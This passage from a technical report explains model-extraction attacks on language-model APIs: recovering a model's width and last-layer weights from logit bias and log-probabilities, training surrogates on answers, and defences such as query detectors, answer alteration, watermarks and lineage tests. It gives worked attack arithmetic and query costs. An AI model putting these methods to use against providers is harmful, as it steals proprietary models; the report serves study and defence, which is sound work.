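The logarithm of the odds, log [*p* / (1 − *p*)], is then *wx* + *b*. Suppose a lender's online service returns 73.1% for *x* = 0 and 95.3% for *x* = 1. The log-odds are about 1 and 3, so two queries are enough to show that *b* is 1 and *w* is 2, which are the model's only parameters.

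A model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 parameters, so *d* + 1 suitable queries are enough to recover them, however much data the owner used in training. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service at the time. They also tested the attack on live services, against models they had trained in their own accounts to stand in for a victim's. On Amazon's service, they copied a model that recognises handwritten digits in 70 seconds, using 650 queries.

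The attacks still worked against the obvious defence, which was to return only "yes" or "no" without the probability. They needed up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

Neural networks are harder because their equations aren't linear, so a program has to search for parameters that fit and may find the wrong ones. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, Tramèr and colleagues used 11,125 queries to make a copy that matched the original on 99.96% of test cases. A large language model has billions of parameters in dozens of layers, and nobody has solved for all of them this way. But its last step is linear, and in 2024 researchers found a way to extract information about the model's parameters from that step.

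### The last layer of a language model

A language model turns the text it receives into a list of *h* numbers called the hidden state, where *h* is the model's width. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a table of parameters, *W*, which has *h* columns and one row for each of the *l* tokens in the model's vocabulary. This produces *l* logits, one raw score for each possible next token. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. LLaMA 65B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192.

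Here is a toy model with five tokens and a width of two:

| Token | Row of *W* | Prompt 1, hidden state (1, 2) | Prompt 2, hidden state (3, 1) | Prompt 3, hidden state (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (1, 2) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose an outsider can see the logits but not *W* or the hidden states. The third column of logits equals the second minus the first. A fourth prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns, because every column comes from only two hidden numbers. The rank is the number of independent columns. It cannot exceed the width, and with enough varied prompts it normally equals the width, so the outsider can find the width by counting independent columns.

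*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) turned this into an attack. Computers round their results, so the columns never match exactly. The attack therefore uses singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that measures how much the columns vary in each independent direction. Directions that come from the hidden state have large singular values and those that come from rounding have tiny ones, so the hidden state's width is the number of values before the sharp drop.

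The researchers tested the method on six open models, whose widths are public. Its estimate was within one of the true value for five of them, including LLaMA 65B. For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, the estimate was 757. The researchers found that this model effectively uses only 757 dimensions, so the estimate was arguably more accurate than the specification.

The same logits also reveal most of *W*. In the toy model, the first two columns form a table with the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4), (0, 5) and (5, 5). That table is *W* multiplied by the two-by-two table of hidden states. The outsider can't undo the multiplication without knowing the hidden states, because many combinations of *W* and hidden states give the same logits. For instance, doubling every number in *W* and halving every hidden state leaves the logits unchanged. Carlini and colleagues therefore recovered *W* up to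 an unknown *h*-by-*h* transformation.

### Getting logits from a public interface

Commercial interfaces did not return logits, but some had two options that together revealed them. OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens, to ban or encourage particular words.

A token's log-probability is its logit minus a number *N* that is the same for every token in that answer. Let R be the most likely token, *i* the token whose logit the customer wants, *z* a logit and *y* a reported log-probability. After the customer adds a bias *B* to token *i*,

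*y*_*i* = *z*_*i* + *B* − *N*

*y*_R = *z*_R − *N*

Subtracting the first line from the second removes *N*, which gives

*z*_R − *z*_*i* = *y*_R − *y*_*i* + *B*

Suppose the logits are 10 for R and 2 for *i*, and the customer adds 20 to *i*. Token *i* now leads by 12, so the interface returns log-probabilities of about 0 for *i* and −12 for R. The formula gives −12 − 0 + 20 = 8, which is the true difference. The customer learns only the differences between logits, but those are enough to find the width.

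Each query can push four chosen tokens into the top five, with R in the remaining place, so it reveals four differences. To recognise a width of 2,048, the customer needs slightly more prompts and slightly more tokens than that:

2,049 × 2,049 / 4 ≈ 1.05 million queries

Carlini and colleagues report fewer than 4 million queries for babbage, an OpenAI model of this width. Their figure is an upper limit, and a real attack needs some extra measurements to make the drop clear. Recovering *W* takes more queries because it needs every token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, the same arithmetic gives about 26 million queries, and Carlini and colleagues report fewer than 40 million.

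### What the attack obtained

OpenAI let the researchers attack five models available on 1 January 2024 and confirmed that they had found the right width for all five.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
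| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers recovered *W* only for ada and babbage, at a total cost of $16. For the other three models, they estimated the cost but did not extract *W*, to protect the weights. The paper's summary gives "under $2,000" for gpt-3.5-turbo, which is consistent with the estimate for the cheaper of the two versions.

Carlini and colleagues did not obtain any layer other than the last, *W*. In LLaMA 65B, *W* has 8,192 × 32,000 parameters, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the model. In Pythia 1.4B it is about 7%. Nobody can run a model with only its last layer, and they saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it. The width is useful to a rival mainly as a clue to the model's total size. OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the gpt-3.5-turbo models, so it evidently considered even the width worth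 protecting.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. Because developers usually choose powers of two, and faulty outputs can only raise the count, they guessed that the true width was 4,096 and, from that, that the model uses about 7 billion parameters for each token. The first guess is shaky, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which isn't a power of two. The second depends on the first and on the model having typical proportions.

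In theory, most of the unknown transformation can also be removed. Nearly all modern language models rescale the hidden state to a standard length just before the last layer, which puts every hidden state on a sphere. *W* stretches that sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse. Someone who finds the exact shape of the ellipse knows *W* except for a rotation or reflection.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, did this for a model with a million parameters and a width of 64, then estimated what larger models would require. Collecting the outputs would cost $1,056 for babbage-002, about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. The calculation is an even bigger obstacle because its running time grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width multiplies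 the time by 64. They estimate that it would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, though they caution that this extrapolation is only a rough guide. A faster algorithm could change this, but so far the last layer of a large model has been much easier to recover roughly than exactly.

### Noticing a silent change

Customers can use the same mathematics to check on a developer. In the toy model, C's logit is exactly halfway between A's and E's for every prompt, because this relation depends only on *W*. The relation also holds for log-probabilities, since subtracting the same number from all three logits preserves it. A real model has thousands of such relations, and Finlayson and colleagues showed that they can work as a signature. An output from one training stage of the small model Pythia-70m satisfied the relations of that stage but not those of the stages just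 before and after it.

If a developer adds a hidden instruction to every prompt, the logits change, but the relations between them stay the same. If the developer retrains the whole model, *W* changes too, and the old relations no longer hold. A customer who records both the logits and their relations can therefore make a reasonable guess at what kind of change took place. Earlier identification tests compared text answers, which show that something has changed but seldom what.

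A cheaper test needs no knowledge of *W*. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to an endpoint, asked for one token back and recorded the log-probabilities. Even an unchanged model gives slightly different values each time, so they compared averages over several requests. In tests on five open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' text-based test.

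They then checked 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found probable changes at several providers, including 11 across 71 endpoints at a provider called Chutes and two across four endpoints at Microsoft's Azure. The test can't distinguish a new model from new software or hardware, so these changes aren't necessarily secret model upgrades.

Hiding log-probabilities would make silent changes harder to notice, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect them from the answers alone.

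### Closing the leak

Google and OpenAI changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. Every available defence reduces what honest customers get or stops only part of the leak.

Removing the bias option is the most effective defense. In 2024 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that recovers full outputs without the option. But customers use it to block unwanted tokens and to force answers into a fixed format. Replacing the option with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve the first use and still stop the attack.

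**Removing log-probabilities** only slows the attack, much as hiding probabilities did in 2016. If R's logit is 10 and token *i*'s is 2, the model starts answering with *i* once the bias added to *i* exceeds 8. The customer can find that point by repeatedly halving the range of possible biases. With a starting range of 100, finding the difference to within a millionth takes 27 queries. Carlini and colleagues reduced this to 3.7 queries per logit by testing many tokens at once, but they needed only a quarter of a query per logit when they could see log-probabilities. Finding babbage's width would therefore take about 15.5 million queries instead of 1.05 million.

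**Allowing either option but not both in the same request** keeps most ordinary uses, and Carlini and colleagues estimate that it makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Finding a width that previously cost $2 to find would still cost only about $20.

Adding noise to the logits works only if the same prompt always gets the same noise and different prompts get different noise. If the server adds fresh random noise to each answer, a customer can repeat a prompt and average the results. Forty repeats reduce the noise by a factor of about six. Adding the same fixed noise to every prompt is useless because it changes the count of independent columns by at most one. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, meet both conditions by calculating the noise from the hidden state and a secret key. Their preferred version resisted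 every attack they tried, and they report that it kept output quality high. Even so, any noise large enough to hide the width can sometimes change which token ranks first.

Limiting bias queries for each prompt would also block the attack, but the developer would have to combine the records of all its customers, since an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts. The developer could instead disguise the model's width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding random numbers to its hidden state. This protects the width but doesn't prevent other uses of the logits.

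The latest work suggests that the bias option leaks slightly more than people thought. In exact arithmetic, bias queries reveal the differences between logits but never their absolute size. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that rounding reveals it. Computers can store only certain numbers, and the gap between one and the next doubles at each power of two. With a carefully chosen bias, the model picks one token if the two leading logits are 30 and 28, and the other if both are 0.125 lower, even though the probabilities are the same.

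Chen and Gong recovered two logits exactly with at most 52 queries per prompt, using only the chosen tokens and a rough idea of the logits' range. They also recovered the last layer of a small model this way, up to the usual transformation. The practical gain for an attacker is modest, since the differences between logits already revealed most of the layer. Developers can largely prevent this leak by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias, which did not change the model's choices in Chen and Gong's tests.

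### Which interfaces still return these numbers

The evidence for 2026 is patchy, and the sources disagree. In late 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned between 5 and 20 log-probabilities. These included all of xAI's models there, several of OpenAI's, such as the GPT-4.1 series, and many open-weight models. Two months earlier, Finlayson and colleagues had described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that still offered log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. Chauvin and colleagues requested the values, so their account is more reliable on xAI.

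*What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that many frontier interfaces expose the top 20 logits. It also found that these values reveal some details of the input that nobody had asked the model about, so exposing them puts more than the parameters at risk.

OpenAI's current API reference still includes log-probabilities in its description of an answer. But OpenAI warns that the options differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, so the reference doesn't show whether its latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, returns them.

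Boyle and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that major models no longer support the queries that the 2024 attack used, but that a customer may still recover the logits by something like the halving method. The 2024 attack therefore appears to be blocked at the large developers, while the slower method still works wherever customers can set a bias.

Some developers have a commercial reason to keep offering log-probabilities, because customers use them to judge a model's confidence, evaluate the model and produce structured output. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), which proposes a watermark that depends on log-probabilities, argues that switching them off would make a service less compatible with common tools.

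### Beyond one layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer, and *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) still described complete recovery as impractical for models with billions of parameters. Researchers made rapid progress in 2026, but under conditions that ordinary customers don't have.

In January, *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) showed mathematically how queries can reveal the weights of attention, the part of a model that relates words to each other. The analysis covers a simplified model, and the paper claims no immediate implications for real ones. In August, Hasan and Vassilev's *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) described an attack on another component, the feed-forward network, inside small image-recognition models. They changed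 its input slightly in many directions and measured how the output curved. With 8,193 queries, they recovered the directions of its first-layer weights with an average similarity above 0.91, where 1 is perfect. They then fitted the remaining parameters, and a model with the copied component gave the same top answer as the original more than 92% of the time. Rounding or noise in the output disrupted the attack, but larger changes to the input mostly restored it.

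Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, went furthest in December. They recovered a complete block, including both attention and a feed-forward network. Language models stack dozens of these blocks. The largest one recovered had just over a million parameters, and the attack needed fewer than one query for every two parameters. The copy's outputs were within 1% of the original's even when the target used the low-precision numbers common in commercial models. Zheng and colleagues also describe a method for models with several layers, which Lin and others published in November. It has worked only on small artificial models that calculate with far more digits than commercial ones.

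Hasan and Vassilev assume that the attacker can feed any list of numbers into the component and read the exact list that comes out, and so do Zheng and colleagues. A customer of a public endpoint can only send and receive tokens, perhaps with a few log-probabilities. These attacks depend on small, precise changes to the input, but replacing one token with another is a large jump, and the model's other layers distort what passes between the customer and the component.

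The attacks are more relevant to interfaces inside a company. Hasan and Vassilev mention split inference, in which different machines run different parts of a model and pass hidden states between them. If one of those machines belonged to a partner or answered requests from strangers, it would give outsiders roughly the access these attacks require. A developer should therefore keep such connections private for both published and unpublished models.

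### Reviewing output options before publication

A publication gate protects a model's parameters only until publication, so the developer should review each model's output options before publishing it. Letting a new model inherit the old one's settings would be risky, because an option that reveals little of value about a cheap, ageing model may reveal something a rival wants to know about its successor.

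The hypothetical developer could add a column for output options to its catalogue. Alder-2 might return five log-probabilities and accept a bias, but not in the same request, while Alder-3 returns only text. The server would check these settings on every endpoint and every version of the interface, just as it checks permission to call the model.

Previews need the same review. If log-probabilities and logit bias are both switched on, a partner with access to Alder-3 could learn its width before launch, perhaps for a few hundred dollars. The partner would be using its own key, so its requests would pass every authorisation check. If the partner needs log-probabilities for its tests, the developer can at least switch off logit bias.

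Finlayson and colleagues note that a developer can retrain part of a model without changing its last layer, *W*. If the developer made Alder-2-Bank from Alder-2 in this way, anyone who recovered Alder-2's last layer would also have the bank's, without calling the bank's model. This would not expose the rest of the bank's model, including whatever it learned from the bank's documents.

It is safer to start with these options switched off. A developer can add log-probabilities later if customers ask for them, but removing them breaks customers' software and can't recall values already collected. Even the strictest settings still expose the text of the answers, and a rival can train a surrogate on that text without solving any equations.

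## Controlled experiments on copying a model's behaviour and on stopping it

An extractor who wants to copy a model's behaviour, but not its parameters, needs only the text of its answers. The extractor chooses queries, collects the target model's replies and trains a smaller model, the surrogate, to imitate them.

Researchers judge a surrogate in two ways. Capability is the share of test questions it gets right, and fidelity is how closely its replies match the target's. If the target gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a surrogate that answers "Canberra" is more capable but less faithful. A rival company mostly wants capability, while fidelity matters more to someone who plans to test attacks on the surrogate before using them on the original.

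In a laboratory, researchers can use an open-weight model as the target and repeat the copying with and without a defence. Nobody can do this when a commercial model is copied, and outsiders see at most the finished copy.

### Six ways to train a surrogate

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compared six extraction methods under the same conditions. The target was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and each surrogate started as an 8-billion-parameter one. The limit was usually 1,000 queries per method.

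The simplest method, SeqKD, trains the surrogate on the target's full replies. Model Leeching puts each query into a template and keeps only the answer from each reply. QEDKS starts from three questions and generates the rest, including follow-ups to earlier replies.

The other three methods also use the surrogate's own replies. SODA trains the surrogate to prefer the target's reply to its own, and LoRD does something similar in repeated rounds. GAD trains a second model to distinguish the target's replies from the surrogate's, and uses its classifications to improve the surrogate.

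| Method | Average accuracy | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 61.1% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| SeqKD | 61.1% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 61.1% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | 59.1% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | 57.4% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | 55.8% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

Accuracy is the average score on six public tests of science, general knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. The fidelity score measures how similar two replies are in meaning, and is 1 for identical texts and roughly 0 for unrelated ones. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences in a reply that repeat earlier ones.

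No method was best on every measure. Model Leeching produced a surrogate that solved almost as many problems as any other, but its style was nothing like the target's, presumably because it was trained only on bare answers. GAD had the lowest average, yet its surrogate was the best of the six at school mathematics, with 86% correct.

Sending more queries did not consistently raise the surrogates' scores. With 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, SeqKD's surrogate scored 60.7%, 61.1% and 60.5%. At 10,000 queries, its fidelity dropped from 0.34 to 0.14, and almost half of its four-word sequences were repetitions. Model Leeching's score fell from 61.7% to 56.3%, while SODA's rose by less than a percentage point.

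Liu and colleagues used the same training settings for every number of queries, so these results don't show that 100 answers are as useful as 10,000. A company that had paid for 10,000 answers would surely change the settings if its model started repeating itself.

### How much the surrogates learned

The Llama model that the researchers started from could already answer questions, and the benchmark does not report its score before training. The surrogate's 61% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of copying.

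The surrogate's score before training was probably close to the 60.7% it reached after SeqKD trained it on 100 answers. SeqKD goes through the answers once and adjusts the surrogate after every 32 of them, so 100 answers lead to at most four small adjustments, too few for the model to learn much. On this estimate, the three best methods added less than half a point with 1,000 queries, and the other three lowered the surrogate's score.

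*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) does report the starting score, and its surrogate learned far more. The surrogate was a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. It solved 0.8% of a set of school word problems at first, and between 52% and 55% after training on the written reasoning of GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

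Questions and final answers alone raised the score only to 3.4%, so most of the gain came from the reasoning. Reasoning added less on harder competition problems, where the surrogate's score rose from 1% to 11% with final answers alone and to between 12% and 16% with reasoning.

The two studies are compatible. Training on a few thousand worked solutions can improve a raw model a great deal, but it adds little if the model's developer has already trained it on such material. How much a rival can gain by copying depends on what the target can do that the rival's own model can't. The October benchmark was badly suited to measuring this because its surrogate's performance changed so little during training.

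### Recognising an extractor's queries

A provider can try to stop the copying by looking for suspicious queries, altering its model's answers, or examining a finished model for signs that it was copied from the provider's.

Single queries seldom give an extractor away, since a request to solve an equation looks the same whoever sends it. In June 2026, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore judged queries in windows of 1,500. Two of the three also worked on the October benchmark. Their detector turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the window with a sample of normal traffic. The comparison uses a standard statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

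MMD² = mean *k*(*x*, *x*′) + mean *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × mean *k*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* and *x*′ are two queries from the window, *y* and *y*′ are two from the normal sample, and *k* is a score for how similar two queries are. The detector adds the average similarity within the window to the average similarity within the normal sample, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. If both groups contain the same mixture of queries, the result is about zero.

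Suppose normal queries have an average similarity of 0.3 to one another, extraction queries 0.7 to one another, and the two kinds 0.2 to each other. A window full of extraction queries then scores 0.7 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. If only a share *p* of the window is extraction queries, the score falls to *p*² × 0.6. At 5% that is 0.0015, or one four-hundredth of the full score, which can be too small to distinguish from the random variation between normal windows.

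The researchers compared 1,000 pairs of normal samples and set the alarm level at the score that only 5% of the pairs exceeded. They then averaged each window's score over 20 normal samples, which smoothed out chance differences and made false alarms much rarer than 5%. With a single sample, the false alarm rate was 5.3%.

The detector flagged 0.3% of normal windows and all windows that contained only extraction queries. When extractors sent 5% of the queries, it flagged 59.0% of windows, rising to 93.7% at 10% and all of them at 25% or more. These are averages over 14 combinations of normal and extraction traffic.

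In the October benchmark, the same type of detector caught all 20 batches of QEDKS queries and none of the 20 batches from SeqKD. The small batch size, 50 queries, probably doesn't explain the failure alone. When Liu, Guo and Dong reduced their windows to 100 queries, the detector still caught nearly all pure extraction traffic, though it caught only 1.2% of windows in which 5% of the queries were for extraction. The benchmark also used a different program to turn queries into numbers, but the June study had tested that program too and found that it worked about as well.

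The more likely explanation is the source of the queries. In the June study, extractors sent queries such as sentences derived from Wikipedia to a service whose normal users submitted film reviews, so the two groups differed in subject as well as purpose. SeqKD's queries came from a pool in which 80% were real people's requests to chatbots. Because the statistic measures the subjects of queries and not their purpose, the three terms of the formula cancel out if an extractor's queries have the same mixture of subjects as everyone else's, however many queries the detector examines.

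The benchmark's false-alarm rates are also much less certain. Only four normal batches were left for testing, so a rate of 0% means that none of the four were flagged. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all normal batches would still score 0% about once in 16 tries.

An extractor can also choose queries that look more normal. In one test by Liu, Guo and Dong, this lowered detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70%, but it also lowered the surrogate's accuracy from 76% to 67%. The provider faces a bigger danger if its normal sample already contains extraction queries. When these made up 5% of the sample, the detector raised false alarms on 63% of normal windows.

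### How many alarms would be false

The effect of even a 0.3% false-alarm rate depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a provider checks 100,000 windows a day, containing 150 million queries in total.

| Windows with extraction queries | Extractor's share of those windows | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10 | 300 | 97% |
| 10 | 5% | 6 | 300 | 98% |
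| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 297 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 590 | 297 | 33% |

If only ten windows contain an attack, a provider that automatically closed every flagged account would shut out about 30 honest customers for each extractor. Staff could investigate 310 alarms a day, but they would need other evidence, such as payment details or links between accounts.

A more sensitive detector can easily make this worse. One alternative detector in the June study caught 70.5% of windows with a 5% share, but also raised alarms on 14.2% of normal ones. In the example, it would find seven of the ten attacks instead of six, but would raise 14,200 false alarms.

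If false alarms happened by chance, waiting for a second alarm from the same account would help, because only about one normal account in 110,000 would trigger two in a row. But a hospital that asks only medical questions may differ from the average customer every day, and the detector would then flag it every time. The provider could instead compare each such customer with that customer's own normal samples, as long as it was confident that the customer was honest when it collected them.

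### Altering the answers

A provider can instead make its answers less useful for training. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine ways of doing this on 10,000 prompts, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the target and a 7-billion-parameter one as the surrogate. Rewording the answers had almost no effect. With the heaviest rewording, the surrogate solved 69.4% of a set of competition mathematics problems, against 67.8% without a defence. When 30% of the answers were replaced with deliberately wrong ones, the surrogate still solved 66.6%, though it became slightly worse at conversation.

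Only removing the reasoning steps did much to prevent copying. The surrogate's mathematics score fell to 31.4%, which Jiang describes as lower than before any training. Its programming didn't suffer, probably because a finished program already contains the steps of the solution.

The same measure cut the target's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%, so a paying customer would have received worse mathematics than the extractor's surrogate produced. That drop is odd, because deleting the working from a finished solution shouldn't change the final answer. The procedure may often have damaged the answers as well, in which case the fall to 31.4% overstates the effect of hiding the reasoning alone.

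Another defence, trace rewriting, has a similar problem. Its developers reported that it cut a surrogate's score from 57.7% to 8.6% while slightly improving the target's. Allouah and colleagues found in the published training data that the rewriting had shortened the typical explanation from 240 words to two. An extractor can learn little from so little text, but a student or an auditor is also left without an explanation to check.

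Antidistillation sampling, a subtler defence, makes the target favour words that a small stand-in for the surrogate would learn less from. Allouah and colleagues tested it on school word problems, where a surrogate scored about 57% without the defence. With the defence, the surrogate scored 34% when the extractor treated every answer alike, and 52% when the extractor gave more weight to the more useful answers. The defence also lowered the target's own accuracy from 87% to 82% and almost tripled the time it took to write.

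They describe the situation as a game. The provider may change its answers only so much before customers notice, and the extractor then makes the best of whatever it receives. This led them to a cheaper defence that mixes a strong model with a weak one. For each possible next word,

released probability ∝ (strong model's probability)^(1 − *γ*) × (weak model's probability)^*γ*

where *γ* sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the strong model gives two words probabilities of 80% and 20%, the weak model gives them 30% and 70%, and *γ* is 0.65. The released probabilities are then about 48% and 52%, so the weak model's preference narrowly wins. The provider gives away less of what makes its model better, and sells a slightly worse model. In the tests, the target's accuracy fell to 82%, and the surrogate scored 39% with an undiscriminating extractor and 49% with a selective one.

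In the October benchmark, these defences had little effect. Antidistillation sampling lowered SeqKD's accuracy by 0.8 points and QEDKS's by 3.5, while SODA's rose by 0.6. Trace rewriting lowered all three by less than a point. The defence tests used a pair of Qwen models instead of the Llamas. Again there is no score for the untrained surrogate, so the effects may be small because the surrogates learned little in the first place.

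Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that defences can look stronger when judged straight after copying than after the surrogate has been trained further.

### Marks that a surrogate inherits

A provider that can't prevent copying may still want to prove it happened. It can hide a statistical mark in its answers and look for that mark later in a suspected copy. In the kind of mark used in the Radioactivity method, a secret key and the preceding words determine which quarter of the vocabulary to favour at each step. The target adds 2 to the logits of those tokens, multiplying their odds by about 7.4. Readers shouldn't notice, but a surrogate trained on the answers may pick up a slight preference for the same tokens.

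The provider tests a suspect model by counting the favoured tokens in its output. Unmarked text of 1,000 tokens should contain about 250, with a standard deviation of 14. A count of 300 or more would occur by chance only about once in several thousand texts of that length.

Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of mark by training surrogates on marked and unmarked answers. The test for Radioactivity, one of the three, gives a *p*-value, the probability of evidence at least this strong if there were no mark. With SeqKD, the *p*-value was 0.32 for the surrogate trained on marked answers and 0.36 for the one trained on unmarked answers, so the test did not detect the mark. With SODA, the evidence for a mark was stronger in the surrogate trained on unmarked answers.

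The QEDKS result is more worrying, because both surrogates got a *p*-value of about 0.000000026, or one in 38 million. An investigator relying on that figure would be almost certain, wrongly, that the unmarked surrogate had learned from marked text. A provider should therefore try such a test on many models known not to have learned from marked text before it accuses anyone. The other two kinds of mark didn't leave reliable evidence either.

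The researchers also rewrote the marked answers before training, either by paraphrasing them or by translating them into French and back. With Radioactivity, translation raised the *p*-value from 0.31 to 0.80, close to the 0.90 of an unmarked surrogate. But 0.31 was already too high to be evidence of the mark, so the experiment can't show whether rewriting defeats a mark that works. Paraphrasing lowered the surrogate's accuracy from 58.1% to 56.1%, translation lowered it to 48.6%, and both made the surrogate much less faithful to the target.

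### Lineage tests

A lineage test gives the target and suspect models the same questions and counts how often their answers agree, so it needs no mark. The benchmark included one such test, DuFFin, with 508 multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Copied from the target? | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | No | 54.7% |
| QEDKS surrogate | Yes | 46.7% |
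| Mistral-7B-Instruct | No | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the untrained surrogate | No | 27.8% |
| SODA surrogate | Yes | 25.4% |
| SeqKD surrogate | Yes | 25.2% |

A useful test would give the copies the highest scores. The copy agreed with the target more than the other model did in only two of the 12 possible pairings of a copy with a non-copy. The two highest scores belong to models from Alibaba's Qwen family, which includes the target. They probably agreed with it because the same company had trained them in similar ways.

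The bottom three rows also suggest that little of the target's behaviour passed to the copies. SeqKD and SODA started from the untrained model, and after training on 1,000 of the target's answers, they agreed with the target slightly less often than before. A test for copying is unlikely to succeed in these conditions, so DuFFin might do better against a more thorough extractor. It would still need a way to distinguish a copy from a model that is merely related to the target.

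### What a brief exposure could yield

At one request a second, a user could collect 1,000 answers in 17 minutes, and the roughly 5,200 that Allouah and colleagues used for school mathematics in an hour and a half. Most known exposures of unpublished models lasted days or weeks. Closing an exposure after a day is therefore too late to prevent copying on the scale of these experiments.

Time is only one of the limits on an extractor. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that a claim about a defence means little unless it states how many queries the extractor can send, how many useful prompts it has, and what the interface lets it send and see. In their case study, one defence looked strong or nearly useless depending on these assumptions.

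Having prompts ready may matter most in a brief exposure. A hobbyist who happens to find an unreleased model has no list of 5,000 hard problems and will probably ask for a drawing or a small website, as people did with GPT-5-Codex-Mini and Mythos. A rival laboratory already has such lists for training and testing its own models, so it could start sending prompts within minutes. It would also know which problems its own model fails.

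The extractor's gain would depend on the gap between the two models. The experiments suggest that a few thousand worked solutions can teach a narrow skill to a model that lacks it, but they give no evidence that an hour's worth of answers would transfer a leading model's general ability. However, the extractor can keep the answers after the exposure ends and train on them again whenever it has a better surrogate or method.

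Most of the defences would come too late or not work at all. Someone who collects 1,000 answers would finish before filling one of the June detector's windows. A new model also has no history of normal traffic to compare with. Marks work only if the developer switched them on before the exposure, and even then they were unreliable in the benchmark.

On an unpublished model, though, the developer can set an alert for any caller outside the preview, which is simpler than judging queries. It then has to judge only the queries from permitted partners, and with 50 partners instead of millions of customers, it can also telephone any partner that triggers an alarm.

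The developer also controls what a preview displays. The reasoning was the most useful part of an answer in the mathematics experiments, so the developer could show it only to preview partners who need it.

### From small models to frontier systems

The largest open-weight target in these studies had 72 billion parameters, and most surrogates had between 3 and 8 billion. Some experiments used answers from commercial models, but trained only small surrogates on them. The experiments understate the risk of commercial copying, because a company that copies a leading model can use a much larger surrogate, adjust its training after each attempt and choose its prompts carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned strong models on only 1,000 examples, evidently getting more out of each example than the October benchmark did.

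Other differences suggest that copying would be harder in practice. Apart from the detectors, the experiments included no obstacles such as rate limits, closed accounts or suspicious staff. In many of them, the target and surrogate also belonged to the same family, which Jiang notes may make copying easier than it would be between two companies' models.

The experiments are also limited by their tasks, which were mostly school and competition mathematics, short programs and multiple-choice questions. Customers now pay for leading models to work for hours on software, using tools and correcting their own mistakes. Copying that ability would require records of long sessions with many steps. Javaheri and colleagues expect similar copying to be possible for such work, but they tested only mathematics and gave further training only to surrogates with at most 3 billion parameters.

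Results don't always carry over, even between small models. Antidistillation sampling relies on a stand-in for the surrogate, and Allouah and colleagues replaced their 3-billion-parameter stand-in with one half the size. At the same strength, the defence cut the target's accuracy to 21%, compared with 82% with the larger one. When they weakened the defence enough to restore the target's accuracy to 82%, a selective extractor's surrogate again reached 52%. A provider would have to find the right strength separately for each of its models.

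## Company and government records of copying campaigns

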